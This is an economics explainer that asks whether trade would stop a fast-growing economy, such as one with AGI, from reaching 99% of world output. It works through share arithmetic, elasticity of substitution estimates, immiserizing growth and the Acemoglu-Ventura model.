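# Does trade limit how far one economy can outgrow the rest of the world?

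## What is the claim that trade ties a large economy to the world's growth rate?

Economies grow at different speeds, yet in modern times no single country has come to produce most of the world's output. Japan and South Korea grew far faster than the world for decades while exporting their goods, and both slowed as they became rich. China has followed a similar course on a larger scale. It is an open question whether this pattern reflects a general limit on how far any economy can outgrow the rest.

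The question has become more pressing because some economists and forecasters expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all the work that people can do, to make growth explosive. By this they mean roughly 30% a year or more, about ten times the pace of recent decades. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, from the funder Coefficient Giving, lists among the objections that 30% is very far outside anything on record, but also notes that growth has sped up greatly over history and could do so again. In *Dreams of Autarky*, the economist Hanson (2001) estimated that the world economy had doubled about every fifteen years over the previous century and about every thousand years before the industrial revolution. At 30% a year, it would double in about 2.6 years.

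Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) asks whether a country with a large head start could end up with more than 99% of world output without attacking anyone. A common reply is that trade would prevent it. On this view, fast growth depends on trade and trade spreads the gains, so once an economy makes up a large part of the world, its growth rate must match the world's.

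### The terms

The *leader* is the economy that grows faster than the others, whether a country, a bloc or a company, and the *rest of the world* is all other economies combined. The leader's *share of world output*, written s, is its output divided by world output, both valued at world market prices. If the leader doubles its production but the price of its goods halves, the value of its output stays the same, and so does its share. The leader *outgrows the world* if its share keeps rising toward 100%, with 99% as the usual marker.

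A *growth rate*, in the arithmetic below, is the rate at which the value of an economy's output rises, measured in the same unit for everyone. The rates are continuous, which means that growth compounds at every moment instead of once a year. (A continuous rate of 30% adds 35% over twelve months; at 3% the difference is negligible.)

An economy's *terms of trade* are the price of what it exports divided by the price of what it imports. When they worsen, the economy has to export more goods to pay for the same imports, and its partners get those goods more cheaply. *Autarky* means not trading with other economies, and the *gains from trade* are how much higher an economy's real income is with trade than in autarky.

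Those gains are a higher level of income, which is different from a higher rate of growth. Suppose an economy's income is 20% higher with trade than without it. If it lost all its trade but kept growing at 3% a year, it would need about six years to recover its earlier income. At 30% a year, it would need about seven months. Trade affects long-run growth only if the gains keep increasing every year, or if isolation lowers the growth rate itself.

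### The argument

People mostly make the argument in passing, and it has no canonical text. Written out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Trade makes growth much easier, so an economy that refuses to trade will fall behind those that do.
2. Trading partners share the gains, so a leader that grows by trading makes the others grow as well.
3. As the leader's share rises, there is ever less outside the leader to trade with, relative to its own size.
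4. Therefore a leader can grow far faster than the world only while it is a small part of the world. Once it is a large part, its growth rate cannot stay far above the world's.

The conclusion does follow if all growth comes from new gains from trade and each side gains the same absolute amount. Suppose the leader starts with 25 units of output and the rest of the world with 75, and trade adds 3 units to each in a year. The leader grows by 12% and the rest of the world by 4%. As the two become closer in size, their growth rates converge, because the same addition is a similar fraction of each. Even under these assumptions, the leader can nearly double its share of world output, from a quarter toward one half, but it can't become larger than the rest of the world.

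Both assumptions are strong. An economy can also grow by inventing things and building machines at home. And trade need not split the gains evenly. The split depends on the terms of trade, which depend on who has alternatives. Forethought observes that a single AI company could charge monopoly prices and keep most of the surplus from working with German factories, for example, whereas competition among several AI companies might leave most of it with the Germans.

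Even if countries split the gains from trade evenly, their economies might not grow evenly. In the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, argued that a leader could win by trading. It would sell drugs, games and software, and spend the proceeds on raw materials and labour for an industrial base that reproduces itself. The customers would be better off, but the leader would own the machines. How far a seller could take this is a large, separate question.

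### Why the premises look plausible

Hanson defended the first premise before the current debate about AI. Hanson was arguing against the idea of a "local singularity", in which one small group makes a run of sudden advances and grows big enough to take over everything. In Hanson's view, the familiar world economy "grows together", with advances in each place depending on advances in all the others. Designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, for example, but a richer world can afford to spend more on the problem. In earlier times, when regions had little contact, the smaller ones grew more slowly.

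This is a good argument against a small leader that tries to grow alone, but a weaker one against a large leader. The benefit Hanson describes comes from belonging to a big division of labour, and an economy with a quarter or half of world output already contains one. Econlib's *Globalization and Its Discontents* argues that the United States, with over 330 million people, a wide range of skills and decent mineral resources, would be worse off without foreign trade, but not nearly as badly off as Canada would be. Hanson also conceded that high levels of autarky are physically possible, and doubted only that people would choose them. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen a technology whose progress a small group could sustain from its own advances alone, but this was a judgement about the technology of 2001.

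A current policy version of the premise about running out of partners concerns China. At the IMF's *2025 China Article IV Consultation Press Conference* (2025), part of the Fund's regular review of the Chinese economy, managing director Kristalina Georgieva warned that the country's size limits how much it can grow by exporting. Cash (2025), in *IMF urges China to make ‘brave choices’*, quotes the phrase "simply too big to generate much (more) growth from exports".

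The underlying arithmetic is simple. If trade balances, the leader's exports cannot be worth more than the whole output of its customers. For a leader with half of world output that is no limit at all. With 90% of world output, exports can be at most 11% of what the leader produces, and with 99%, at most 1%. (Lending to the customers can stretch the limit, but only for as long as the leader is willing to lend.)

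The IMF's advice to China, however, is hard to reconcile with the conclusion that trade ties a large economy to the world's growth rate. The IMF urges China to shift from exports and investment to domestic consumption and to lower barriers to trade inside the country. It estimates that the full set of reforms could raise Chinese output by about 2.5% by 2030. Georgieva's warning is about growth through exports. A large economy that can no longer keep increasing its exports may still sell more at home, provided that it can make or buy what its producers need.

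The historical record probably does more than any of the premises to make the conclusion seem right. According to *Asiaphoria Meet Regression to the Mean*, episodes of very rapid growth tend to be short and to end in a return to roughly the world average. But most of the countries that grew this fast were a small part of the world economy. South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore all slowed down as their incomes approached those of rich countries, and none of them had more than a few percent of world output, so a lack of foreign trading partners is unlikely to be the reason. More likely, they had been catching up by adopting methods others already used, and had less left to copy. A leader at the frontier of technology has no one to catch up with, so their slowdown gives little guidance about how its own size would affect its growth.

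A fast-growing firm is an equally poor guide. A car maker that sells one car in a thousand can double its sales every couple of years, but the size of the car market eventually forces it to slow down. A whole economy can move into other products, including ones that do not exist yet.

### How shares and growth rates fit together

Some of the argument's appeal comes from arithmetic that holds whether or not anyone trades. World growth is an average of the leader's growth and everyone else's, weighted by their shares of output:

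world growth = s × leader's growth + (1 − s) × growth of the rest of the world

The IMF projected that China's economy would grow 5% in 2025 and said that China was contributing about 30% of global growth. When the world economy grows 3%, a country growing 5% contributes 30% of that growth if it accounts for 18% of world output, because 0.18 × 5% is 0.9%, which is 30% of 3%.

For following a share over time, odds are more convenient than percentages. The odds s/(1 − s) are simply the leader's output divided by the output of the rest of the world. A ratio grows at the difference between the growth rates of its top and its bottom, so

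growth rate of s/(1 − s) = leader's growth − growth of the rest of the world

If an economy grows at the same rate as the rest of the world, its share of world output stays the same. In Forethought's example, if the United States has eight times the output of the United Kingdom and both grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio will still be eight in a century. If the economy grows even slightly faster than the rest of the world, its share rises. In the Chinese illustration, the rest of the world would be growing at about 2.6%, which is 2.4 percentage points slower than China. If that gap lasted, China's share would take about 62 years to rise from 18% to one half and about 250 years to reach 99%. This is not a forecast; the IMF expected Chinese growth to slow to 4.5% in 2026. Under ordinary growth, outgrowing the world takes so long that something else will almost certainly intervene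 first.

Under explosive growth, the same formula gives a very different timescale. If a leader with 25% of world output, about the share Forethought gives for the United States, grows at 30% a year while everyone else grows at 3%, the odds start at 1 to 3 and grow at 27% a year. They triple to 1 to 1 in about four years and reach 99 to 1, 297 times their starting value, in about 21 years.

| Years from start | Leader's share | World growth | Leader's growth minus world growth | Leader's growth minus that of the rest of the world |
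|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 9.75% | 20.25 points | 27 points |
| 4.1 | 50% | 16.5% | 13.5 points | 27 points |
| 12.2 | 90% | 27.3% | 2.7 points | 27 points |
| 21.1 | 99% | 29.7% | 0.3 points | 27 points |

(With 30% and 3% compounding once a year instead of continuously, the leader would reach one half after 4.7 years and 99% after 24.5.)

In this example, the rest of the world's output rises by 88% over the 21 years, so the leader has more to trade with at the end than at the beginning. The outside world shrinks only relative to the leader, whose output multiplies about 560 times. The leader could therefore import more than before, and a shortage of trading partners would limit its growth only if that growth needed imports to rise as fast as its own output.

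The leader's share of world output also follows an S-shaped curve. It rises by almost 7 percentage points a year when it is at 50% and by about a quarter of a point a year when it is at 99%. The leader's growth rate is the same at both points, but someone looking only at the share might think the leader had hit a ceiling.

### Three things "converges" can mean

In the last row of the table, the leader's growth is within 0.3 points of the world's. The world average has risen to the leader's rate because the leader now makes up nearly all of the world economy. This arithmetic applies to any economy that pulls ahead for long enough, and it puts no limit on the leader's share. The informal argument's conclusion that a large leader's growth rate must converge to the world rate is therefore literally true, even where its intended implication, that the leader can't outgrow the world, is false.

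For trade to tie a fast-growing large economy to the world's growth rate, either this leader must slow down or the rest of the world must speed up. The leader might slow down because its export prices fall as it sells more abroad, or because it runs short of something that only foreigners can supply. The rest of the world might speed up because it copies the leader's technology or buys the leader's machines cheaply. Either way, the gap between their growth rates narrows, and that gap alone determines how fast the leader's output rises relative to everyone else's. It is therefore more useful to compare the leader with the other economies than with a world average that includes the leader, which makes the claim sound safer than it is.

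The two possibilities can have the same effect on the leader's share but very different effects on world growth. If the leader again starts with a 25% share and a growth gap of 27 points, and the gap halves every five years, its share levels off at about 70%. World growth ends up back near 3% if the gap closes because the leader slows down, but reaches about 30%, the leader's original rate, if it closes because the others speed up.

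The gap between the two growth rates also has to shrink fast, because the share keeps rising for as long as any gap remains. The share would level off at about 94% if the gap halved every ten years, but it would pass 99% if the gap halved every fifteen.

A small extension of the strict version shows what the dispute depends on. As before, let new gains from trade add the same absolute amount to both sides each year, equal to 2% of the output of the rest of the world. Each side now also has a source of growth at home, which adds 24% a year for the leader and 1% for the rest of the world. At the start, when the rest of the world is three times the leader's size, trade adds 6 points to the leader's growth and 2 points to the rest of the world's, bringing the totals to 30% and 3%, as in the table.

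Now the leader does slow down as the outside world shrinks. Its growth falls to 26% when it has half of world output and approaches 24% as its share nears 100%. Yet it still reaches one half after about four and a half years. All three premises hold in this example (trade helps, the partners split the gains evenly and the outside world dwindles), and together they lengthen the time the leader takes to reach 99% from 21 years to about 26.

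Trade would keep the leader's share below 100% only if it added more to the others' growth than the leader's advantage in growth at home, which here is 23 points a year. With no such advantage, the share settles at one half, as in the strict version. Between those cases, the share depends on how much trade raises growth in the rest of the world and how much it lowers the leader's, and the informal argument includes no estimate of either. Trade could do both most directly through prices, because a leader that produces more and more for customers who grow more slowly may have to keep lowering its prices to them.

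## How much do falling export prices slow an economy that outgrows its customers?

How far a leader has to cut its prices to sell its fast-growing output depends on the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), which measures how readily buyers switch between different countries' goods when relative prices change. If σ is 2, a 1% fall in the price of a country's goods relative to other countries' goods raises the relative quantity it sells by about 2%.

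### One variety per country

Economists often work this out with a model that Paul Armington published in 1969. In the model, each country makes its own variety of goods, which no other country can make, and buyers everywhere want some of each. French goods can only partly replace German ones. How readily buyers switch between countries' goods when relative prices change is called the elasticity of substitution, σ, and it stays the same however far prices move.

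Take just two economies, the leader and the rest of the world, with the same tastes and no costs of trading. Let Q be the leader's physical output divided by that of the rest of the world, and let P be the price of the leader's goods divided by the price of everyone else's. P is then the leader's terms of trade. The effect on the leader's share follows in three steps:

1. By the definition of σ, buyers purchase the two varieties in the ratio P^(−σ), in units that make this ratio 1 when the prices are equal.
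2. Prices settle where people buy everything that the two economies make. Then Q = P^(−σ), which is the same as P = Q^(−1/σ).
3. The odds of the leader's share, s/(1 − s), are the value of its output divided by the value of everyone else's, which is P × Q. Replacing P with Q^(−1/σ) gives

s/(1 − s) = Q^((σ−1)/σ)

In terms of growth rates, this becomes

growth rate of s/(1 − s) = (1 − 1/σ) × (leader's physical growth − physical growth of the rest of the world)

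If the leader doubles its output relative to the rest of the world, its relative price falls by 11% at σ = 6 and by 29% at σ = 2, so the relative value of its output rises by 78% and 41% respectively, instead of 100%.

If σ is above 1, the leader's share still rises toward 100%, but more slowly than it would if export prices held steady. At σ = 1, the price falls as fast as the quantity rises, so the share stays constant. Below 1, the share falls, just as farmers can earn less from a bumper harvest than from an ordinary one.

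Consider again a leader with 25% of world output that grows at 30% a year while everyone else grows at 3%, but let these now be the growth rates of physical quantities. The gap is still 27 points:

| σ | Yearly fall in the leader's relative price | Growth of the odds | Years to a 50% share | Years to a 99% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No price change | 0 | 27 points | 4 | 21 |
| 6 | 4.5% | 22.5 points | 5 | 25 |
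| 4 | 6.75% | 20.25 points | 5 | 28 |
| 2 | 13.5% | 13.5 points | 8 | 42 |
| 1.45 | 18.6% | 8.4 points | 13 | 68 |
| 1 | 27% | 0 | never | never |
| 0.76 | 35.5% | −8.5 points | never | never |

So whether σ is 6 or 4 hardly matters here, but whether it is 2 or 1 matters enormously.

The times for low values of σ rely on extreme extrapolation, because nobody has measured how buyers respond to such large price changes. At σ = 6, the leader reaches 99% when its relative output has grown about 930-fold and its relative price has fallen to about a third of its starting level. At σ = 2, its relative output has to grow about 88,000-fold, and its relative price falls to less than half a percent of its starting level.

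The Armington model probably overstates the price fall, because it assumes the leader can only make more of the same goods. A real economy can also make new kinds of goods. If these differ as much from its old goods as from foreign ones, only making more of each good pushes prices down. At σ = 2, the leader would reach 99% in about 28 years instead of 42 if half of the 27-point gap came from new goods.

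Trade costs, or a plain preference for home goods, also soften the fall, because more of the extra output finds buyers at home. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026), in *Tariffs in 2025*, put American imports at 10.8% of GDP in 2024, whereas a country with a quarter of world output would spend three quarters of its income on imports if trade were frictionless. If barriers, equal in both directions, are high enough that the leader starts out spending 8% of its income on imports, it takes about 33 years to reach 99% at σ = 2, and about 23 at σ = 6. (Output here is valued at factory prices, before shipping costs.)

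### What the leader's people can buy

A share of world output at market prices is not the same thing as a standard of living. To see what the leader itself loses, one needs its real income, meaning its income divided by the price of everything it buys. Huang, Kleinman and colleagues (2025), in *Accommodating Emerging Giants in the Global Economy*, derive it for the Armington model as

real income = productivity × (share of spending on own goods)^(−1/(σ−1))

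where incomes are per worker. In autarky a country buys only its own goods, so the share is 1 and real income equals productivity. The gains from trade are largest for a country that spends little on its own goods, particularly if σ is low and foreign goods are therefore hard to replace.

The formula does not depend on each country having a single variety. Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, found that an important class of trade models gives the same formula, even though the reasons for trade differ from model to model. They concluded that a decade of research on individual exporting firms had so far done little to change estimates of the gains from trade.

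Without trade costs, people everywhere spend the same fraction of their income on the leader's goods, and that fraction is s. At σ = 6, the 25% example then develops like this:

| Leader's share | Leader's real income, as a multiple of autarky | Real income of the rest of the world, as a multiple of autarky | Leader's real growth | Real growth of the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.32 | 1.06 | 26.6% | 4.1% |
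| 50% | 1.15 | 1.15 | 27.8% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.02 | 1.58 | 29.6% | 7.1% |
| 99% | 1.002 | 2.51 | 30.0% | 7.5% |

The growth rates in the table come from combining the real-income formula with the one for the odds:

leader's real growth = its physical growth − (1 − s) × (gap in physical growth)/σ

Falling export prices therefore slow the leader most while it is small. With a quarter of world output and free trade, it sells three quarters of what it makes to foreigners, so a lower export price hurts it a lot. Once it has 99% of world output, it sells only 1% abroad, so the export price barely matters. Its real growth therefore speeds up as its share rises, approaching the 30% it would have in autarky. This is the opposite of the informal argument, in which a leader can grow fast only until it becomes large.

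The informal argument is right that trade shares the gains. The rest of the world's output grows by only 3% a year, but its real income eventually grows by 7.5% a year at σ = 6, or 16.5% at σ = 2, because what it buys from the leader keeps getting cheaper. This helps the rest of the world a great deal, but the leader's real income still grows 22.5 percentage points faster at σ = 6 and 13.5 points faster at σ = 2.

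The leader loses its bonus from trade as it outgrows its customers. At σ = 6, the multiple falls from 1.32 to 1, which leaves the leader's income 24% lower than if it had kept the bonus. This is a one-time loss in the level of income, and at 30% a year, about eleven months of growth make up for it. At σ = 2, the multiple starts at 4, and making up for the loss takes about four and a half years.

The gain from trade is much smaller for an economy like the United States, which buys most of its goods at home. Using the same formula, Tamberi (2025), in *The dynamics of the trade elasticity*, calculates that Americans are 2.4% better off than they would be without foreign trade, or 4.5% if domestic goods are harder to substitute for foreign ones. A country growing at 30% a year would make up for losing that gain in one or two months.

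These numbers may be too low. Huang and colleagues note that trade in parts and materials typically magnifies the gains, and a formula in which every good has substitutes can't capture an input that nobody else can supply. (At σ = 1 or below, every variety is indispensable, and a country in autarky has no real income at all.)

A more basic objection is that trade might raise the growth rate itself. In *Trapped Factors and China's Impact on Global Growth*, Bloom, Romer and colleagues (2014) were puzzled that standard calculations put the American gains from trade at only a few percent of GDP. They built a model in which firms in rich countries invent more when poorer countries can afford to buy more from them. In it, opening up to low-wage countries in the decade around China's entry into the World Trade Organization raises rich countries' long-run growth from 2.0% to almost 2.4% a year. They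 value this increase at 16% of consumption, several times the usual estimate of the total gains from trade.

This objection is correct. If trade raises the leader's growth rate, the leader slows down as foreign sales become a smaller part of its total sales, and its people lose far more than they would from a one-time drop of a few percent in income. But the leader still reaches 99%, only later, if its advantage in growth at home is large, as in the earlier example where trade at first adds 6 percentage points to its growth.

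### Growth that makes the grower poorer

A growing country can, in principle, lose more from falling export prices than it gains from growth. Bhagwati (1958), in *Immiserizing Growth*, worked out when this happens in a model with two countries and two goods, where only one country grows. He first asked how far that country's terms of trade would have to worsen to cancel the benefit of growth exactly, and then whether they would worsen that far.

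If imports became expensive enough to cancel the growing country's gain, its people would buy less of them and its own producers would make more of the same goods. Foreigners might also supply less. If they would still supply more than the country wanted at those prices, import prices will not rise that far, and the country keeps some of its gain. If they would supply too little, import prices will rise further, and the country will be worse off than if it had never grown.

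For this to happen, foreigners must spend less in total on the country's exports when these become cheaper, or growth must shrink the country's own production of the goods it imports, or both. If a country gains workers but no land, for example, its labour-intensive industries may expand by drawing labour and land away from farming, so it has to import more food. The country must also depend heavily on imports and have trouble replacing them.

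In the frictionless Armington model, Bhagwati's criterion implies that if the rest of the world does not grow, growth makes the leader poorer when the elasticity of substitution σ is less than 1 − s, where s is the leader's share of world output. For a leader with 25% of world output, σ would have to be below 0.75. The threshold falls to 0.5 at a 50% share and 0.01 at 99%. Immiserizing growth is thus a danger for small and mid-sized exporters whose products have few substitutes, but hardly one for an economy that already produces most of the world's output.

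A leading economy that acts as a unit can also avoid the fall in export prices. It can export the same quantity as before, get the same imports in return, and keep all of its extra output at home. Competing private exporters would not limit their exports voluntarily, but a government could make them do so with an export tax or quota.

Bhagwati built on work by John Hicks and Harry Johnson in the early 1950s, when economists worried that American growth would leave other countries chronically short of dollars. The effect of growth on trading partners depends on which industries grow, as Huang and colleagues also point out. *Export-biased* growth is concentrated in goods that a country already sells abroad, so it floods the country's export markets, worsens its terms of trade and benefits its customers. *Import-biased* growth is concentrated in goods the country used to import. It then needs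 fewer imports, their price falls, and its terms of trade improve.

The Armington model rules out import-biased growth because it assumes that no country can make another country's variety. This is a serious omission for a leader with AGI, because AGI would presumably help it make the machinery, chemicals and clothing it now imports, as well as more software. To the extent that it does, the leader's export prices need not fall as much, and its share of world output would rise faster than in the tables above.

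The premise that trade shares the gains from growth looks weakest when growth is import-biased, meaning that the leading economy gets better at making what it used to import. It then needs less of what its partners sell, and they may lose some of what they had been gaining from trade. *Immiserizing Growth As Seen By Bhagwati, Samuelson, And Others* (2007) contrasts Bhagwati's case, in which a developing country exports more of its traditional products into weak demand, with a later one from Paul Samuelson, in which an industrialised country loses because of what its trading partner does. The partners can end up worse off than before the leader grew, although, at least in simple models, they can't end up worse off than they would be without trade.

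### Estimates of σ

Economists mostly estimate σ from how imports respond when a tariff raises their price. They usually publish a *trade elasticity*, which is the percentage by which trade falls when trade costs rise by 1%. In the Armington model, this number equals σ if the value of trade excludes tariff payments and σ − 1 if it includes them. Two studies whose published elasticities differ by 1 may therefore imply the same σ.

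For a long time the usual values were high. Huang and colleagues use a trade elasticity of 4 (σ = 5) and mention that a standard handbook survey uses 5 (σ = 6). They consider values from 2 to 12 empirically plausible.

Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar (2020) find much lower elasticities in *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities*. Governments set tariffs partly in response to trade, for instance when a surge of imports leads domestic producers to lobby for protection, which makes the effect of tariffs on trade hard to measure. But under World Trade Organization rules, a country that changes its standard tariff on a product has to change it for all members that have no special agreement with it. A small exporter of shoes may therefore face a new tariff that its own exports did nothing to cause. Boehm and colleagues compared such exporters with those exempted by special agreements,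 using data on 183 economies and more than 5,000 product categories from 1995 to 2018. They found an elasticity of 0.76 after one year, 1.24 after five and 2.12 after ten. Their trade values exclude tariffs, so in the Armington model these are values of σ itself.

They also traced the source of the older, higher estimates. A conventional comparison across countries gave them an elasticity of about 7, which dropped to about 1 when they allowed for lasting ties between particular pairs of countries in particular products. Countries that trade a lot with each other for other reasons also tend to have low tariffs, so in the conventional comparison all of that trade looks like an effect of low tariffs.

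*Recovering Credible Trade Elasticities from Incredible Trade Reforms* reaches the opposite conclusion about the long run. It uses American imports from China and Vietnam between 1974 and 2017, and a model of how exporters invest when they are unsure how long a tariff will last. It puts the trade elasticity at about 3 in the short run and about 14 in the long run. On this account, estimates like those of Boehm and colleagues are too low because firms expect policy to change again and so respond only partly.

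Other recent estimates lie in between. *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* (2025) finds a long-run trade elasticity of 3 and takes σ to be about 4. Tamberi estimates an elasticity of 1.4 in the short run and 3.7 in the long run from the American tariffs of 2018, after correcting for their introduction in waves. The table shows what the long-run estimates imply for a leader that starts at 25% with a 27-point gap in physical growth. The ends of each range come from treating the published elasticity as σ or as σ − 1.

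| Source | σ soon after a price change | σ in the long run | Years to a 99% share, at the long-run σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boehm and colleagues | 0.76 | 2.1 | 40 |
| *Geopolitical Barriers to Globalization* | about 3 | about 4 | 28 |
| Tamberi | 1.4–2.4 | 3.7–4.7 | 27–29 |
| *Recovering Credible Trade Elasticities from Incredible Trade Reforms* | 3–4 | 14–15 | 23 |

The long-run estimates differ by a factor of seven, but the times differ by less than a factor of two, and none of the estimates is close to 1. Estimates that allow for permanent price changes seem more relevant to a leader whose prices fall year after year and are unlikely to rise again, which favours the shorter times. However, China and Vietnam may be unusual because their sales to the United States grew most.

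Short-run estimates imply a larger slowdown. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal studied the American tariffs of 2025 from one quarter to the next. They put σ at 1.91 between different foreign suppliers of the same product, but at only 1.12 between imported and American goods, with a margin of error that easily includes 1. The choice between imported and home-made goods matters most when a leader tries to sell ever more to the rest of the world. If σ stayed at 1.12, the leader would need almost 200 years to reach 99%. *Sector-Specific Substitution and the Effect of Sectoral Shocks* (2025) has an estimate of 1.45, which would mean about 68 years.

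### Slow buyers and a fast seller

Buyers need time to switch because manufacturers have to redesign their products around different inputs, retool, and test and approve new suppliers, as *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026) explains. Estimates of how long this takes vary widely. Tamberi finds that the response to the 2018 tariffs settled within about 15 months, Boehm and colleagues find seven to ten years, and Anderson and Yotov (2022) find 16 to 17 years. Economists have long used values of σ between 1 and 2 to model business cycles, but have needed 10 to 15 to model trade liberalisation. Slow adjustment is a natural explanation for the difference.

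Buyers' delay in responding to price cuts matters little in an ordinary economy, because at 3% a year output grows by only a quarter to a third in seven to ten years. At 30% a year, it grows 8- to 20-fold. Most of the leader's price cuts would then be too recent for buyers to have fully responded, so the leader would have to cut prices by more than the long-run σ suggests. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) uses a rule of thumb from the work of Boehm and colleagues, which multiplies the long-run trade elasticity (σ − 1) by 0.38. This lowers a σ of 6 to 2.9 and raises the time the leader takes to reach a 99% share from 25 years to 32.

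But using a short-run value of σ for the whole period exaggerates the problem, because buyers keep responding to old price cuts as new ones arrive. Suppose that σ is 0.76 at first, as Boehm and colleagues found after one year, and that buyers close half of the remaining distance to 2.12 every five years. With a constant 27-point gap, the leader's share falls from 25% to about 24% in the first year or so. It is back at 25% before the end of the third year and reaches 99% after about 44 years, compared with 40 if buyers adjusted at once.

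Short-run values of σ matter much more if the leader's growth keeps accelerating, because recent price cuts are then always much larger than older ones. If the gap in growth rates doubled every five years, the leader's effective σ would be 1.44. If it doubled every year, the effective σ would be 0.99, and the leader's share would stop rising no matter how much it produced. No economy could keep that up for long, and AI that speeds up production might well speed up retooling too. Still, for a few years, a sudden burst of growth could mostly mean cheap goods for everyone else.

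All of these calculations take the growth of the leader's physical output as given. But if the leader builds its factories partly from imported goods, falling export prices also make new factories more expensive, which may slow the growth of its output.

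## When do all trading economies end up growing at the same rate?

If falling export prices make new factories more expensive, an economy earns a lower return on building them and may build fewer. *The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) builds a model of the world economy around this idea. In the model, all countries that trade end up growing at the same rate, however much their policies and technologies differ. The effect comes entirely through prices, because the model assumes that countries do not copy each other's technology and that machines do not become less productive as a country gets more of them.

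Models in which all trading economies end up growing at the same rate are probably the closest economists have come to proving that trade ties a leader to the rest of the world. They are rarer than one might expect. In *A Global View of Economic Growth*, a survey of models of trade and growth, Ventura (2005) points out that a substantial part of growth theory assumes countries don't trade with each other. Yet between 1870 and 1998, income per person tended to grow fastest in the regions and periods where trade grew fastest (the correlation is 0.64). As Ventura notes, this doesn't show which caused which.

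### A world with only machines

In the basic model, each country has a stock of machines and no other resources. Twice as many machines make twice as much, so even without trade a country could keep growing at a constant rate, and countries with different policies would grow at different rates forever.

As in the Armington model, each country makes its own products, which here are parts and materials. These cross borders freely, but finished goods and financial assets don't. People everywhere combine the parts and materials with the services of local machines to make consumer goods and new machines. The *traded share* (τ) is the share of spending that goes to internationally traded inputs.

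Countries differ in the number of products they can make (μ), their investment efficiency (φ), and their impatience (ρ). Investment efficiency measures how many new machines a country gets from given inputs, and depends on things like taxes and property rights. Impatience is the fraction of their wealth that households consume each year.

The model then works as follows:

1. One machine makes one unit of a product per year, and firms compete, so what a machine earns in a year equals the price of the country's products. Call both r, measured against a basket of products from the whole world. For a small country, r is then its terms of trade.
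2. A new machine costs r^(1−τ)/φ. The local inputs cost r, and the traded inputs cost 1, because they come from the world basket.
3. Dividing a machine's earnings by its cost gives the return on investment, φ × r^τ. Households consume a fraction ρ of their wealth and reinvest the rest, so

growth of capital = φ × r^τ − ρ

4. Customers buy less from a country if its products are expensive. When trade balances, the country's share of world output is

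s = μ × r^(1−σ)

The last two equations describe how each country's economy changes over time. With Acemoglu and Ventura's values, σ = 2.6 and τ = 0.3, a country that doubles its share of world output just by building more machines has to cut its prices by 35% to sell everything it makes. Its machines then earn 35% less. New machines also become cheaper, but only by 26%, because the traded inputs cost as much as before. The return on investment therefore falls by 12%, and the country invests less.

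Other countries' products, by contrast, become relatively scarce, so their prices rise and their owners invest more. This continues until all countries grow at the same rate, x. By then, the export prices of a country that invests efficiently have fallen just enough to cancel its advantage, and they fall no further.

At that point the return in every country must equal ρ + x. Putting this into the equation for the share gives

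s = μ × (φ/(ρ + x))^((σ−1)/τ)

So good policies, patience and a wide range of products make a country's economy larger, but do not make it grow faster than others in the long run. Near this end point, a country closes a fraction τ(ρ + x)/σ of the remaining distance each year. Acemoglu and Ventura emphasise that even a small amount of trade is enough to give every country the same long-run growth rate. (They assume that σ is above 1, which rules out immiserizing growth.)

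### Growth and export prices in 79 countries

The model depends on export prices falling when a country builds up capital. Acemoglu and Ventura looked for this effect in data on 79 countries from 1965 to 1985. At first sight it is absent, because faster-growing countries had neither better nor worse terms of trade than the others.

But a country that grows by building more factories for the same products has to sell them more cheaply, whereas one that grows by making better or newer products can charge more. To isolate the first kind of growth, Acemoglu and Ventura used the fact that countries with low incomes for their levels of schooling and health tend to grow fast, because they are still building up capital. They predicted each country's growth from its income in 1965, holding schooling, life expectancy and membership of the oil exporters' cartel OPEC constant, and compared the predictions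 with changes in the terms of trade.

One extra percentage point of growth from this source was associated with terms of trade that worsened by an extra 0.6 points a year (standard error 0.27). In the model, the 0.6 equals 1/(σ − 1), which makes σ about 2.7, though the paper uses 2.6.

The estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for σ runs from about 1.9 to 14, which covers nearly all of the estimates from tariffs. Without the five OPEC countries, the effect is about the same size but no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Poor countries may also have been improving their technology while they built up capital. Acemoglu and Ventura argue that this would hide part of the price fall, so their estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

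Ourens (2018), in *Uneven growth in the extensive margin*, reproduced the result and extended it to 2005. With 55 countries, the effect was slightly larger, at 0.69, and did not depend on a country's population. This is mild support for applying the result to a large leading economy, but no country in the data produced most of the world's output.

Ourens also found an exception in countries that mainly export farm products, which have tended to grow slowly while their terms of trade worsened. Ourens attributes this to a lack of new products. In one set of trade data, the number of manufactured goods that a country exported rose by 38% per decade on average, but the number of farm goods rose by only 16%. Countries that added more export products also tended to have better terms of trade. Ourens cites a similar explanation by Paul Krugman for why Japan's export prices didn't fall when it grew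 very fast between 1955 and 1965. Krugman argued that Japan kept moving into new kinds of exports, so it didn't have to sell ever more of the old ones.

The plain comparison, in which faster growth comes with no change in the terms of trade, may be more relevant to a leader with AGI than the 0.6 estimate. That estimate describes countries that catch up by building more of the same kinds of factories, while a leader at the frontier would probably get much more of its growth from new products.

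There is also evidence that falling export prices are not the main reason countries have grown at similar rates. Acemoglu and Ventura set τ at 0.3, roughly the ratio of exports to output in rich countries other than the United States and Japan. They also add depreciation and population growth to ρ + x, for a total of about 10% a year. With these values, their formula implies that countries close 1.1% of the distance to their end point each year, but studies of actual growth find about 2%. The model also produces larger income differences between countries than actually exist. Acemoglu and Ventura suggest that diminishing returns to capital and technological catch-up also play a part. AGI could remove much of the diminishing returns, which arise largely because there are only so many workers to use the capital.

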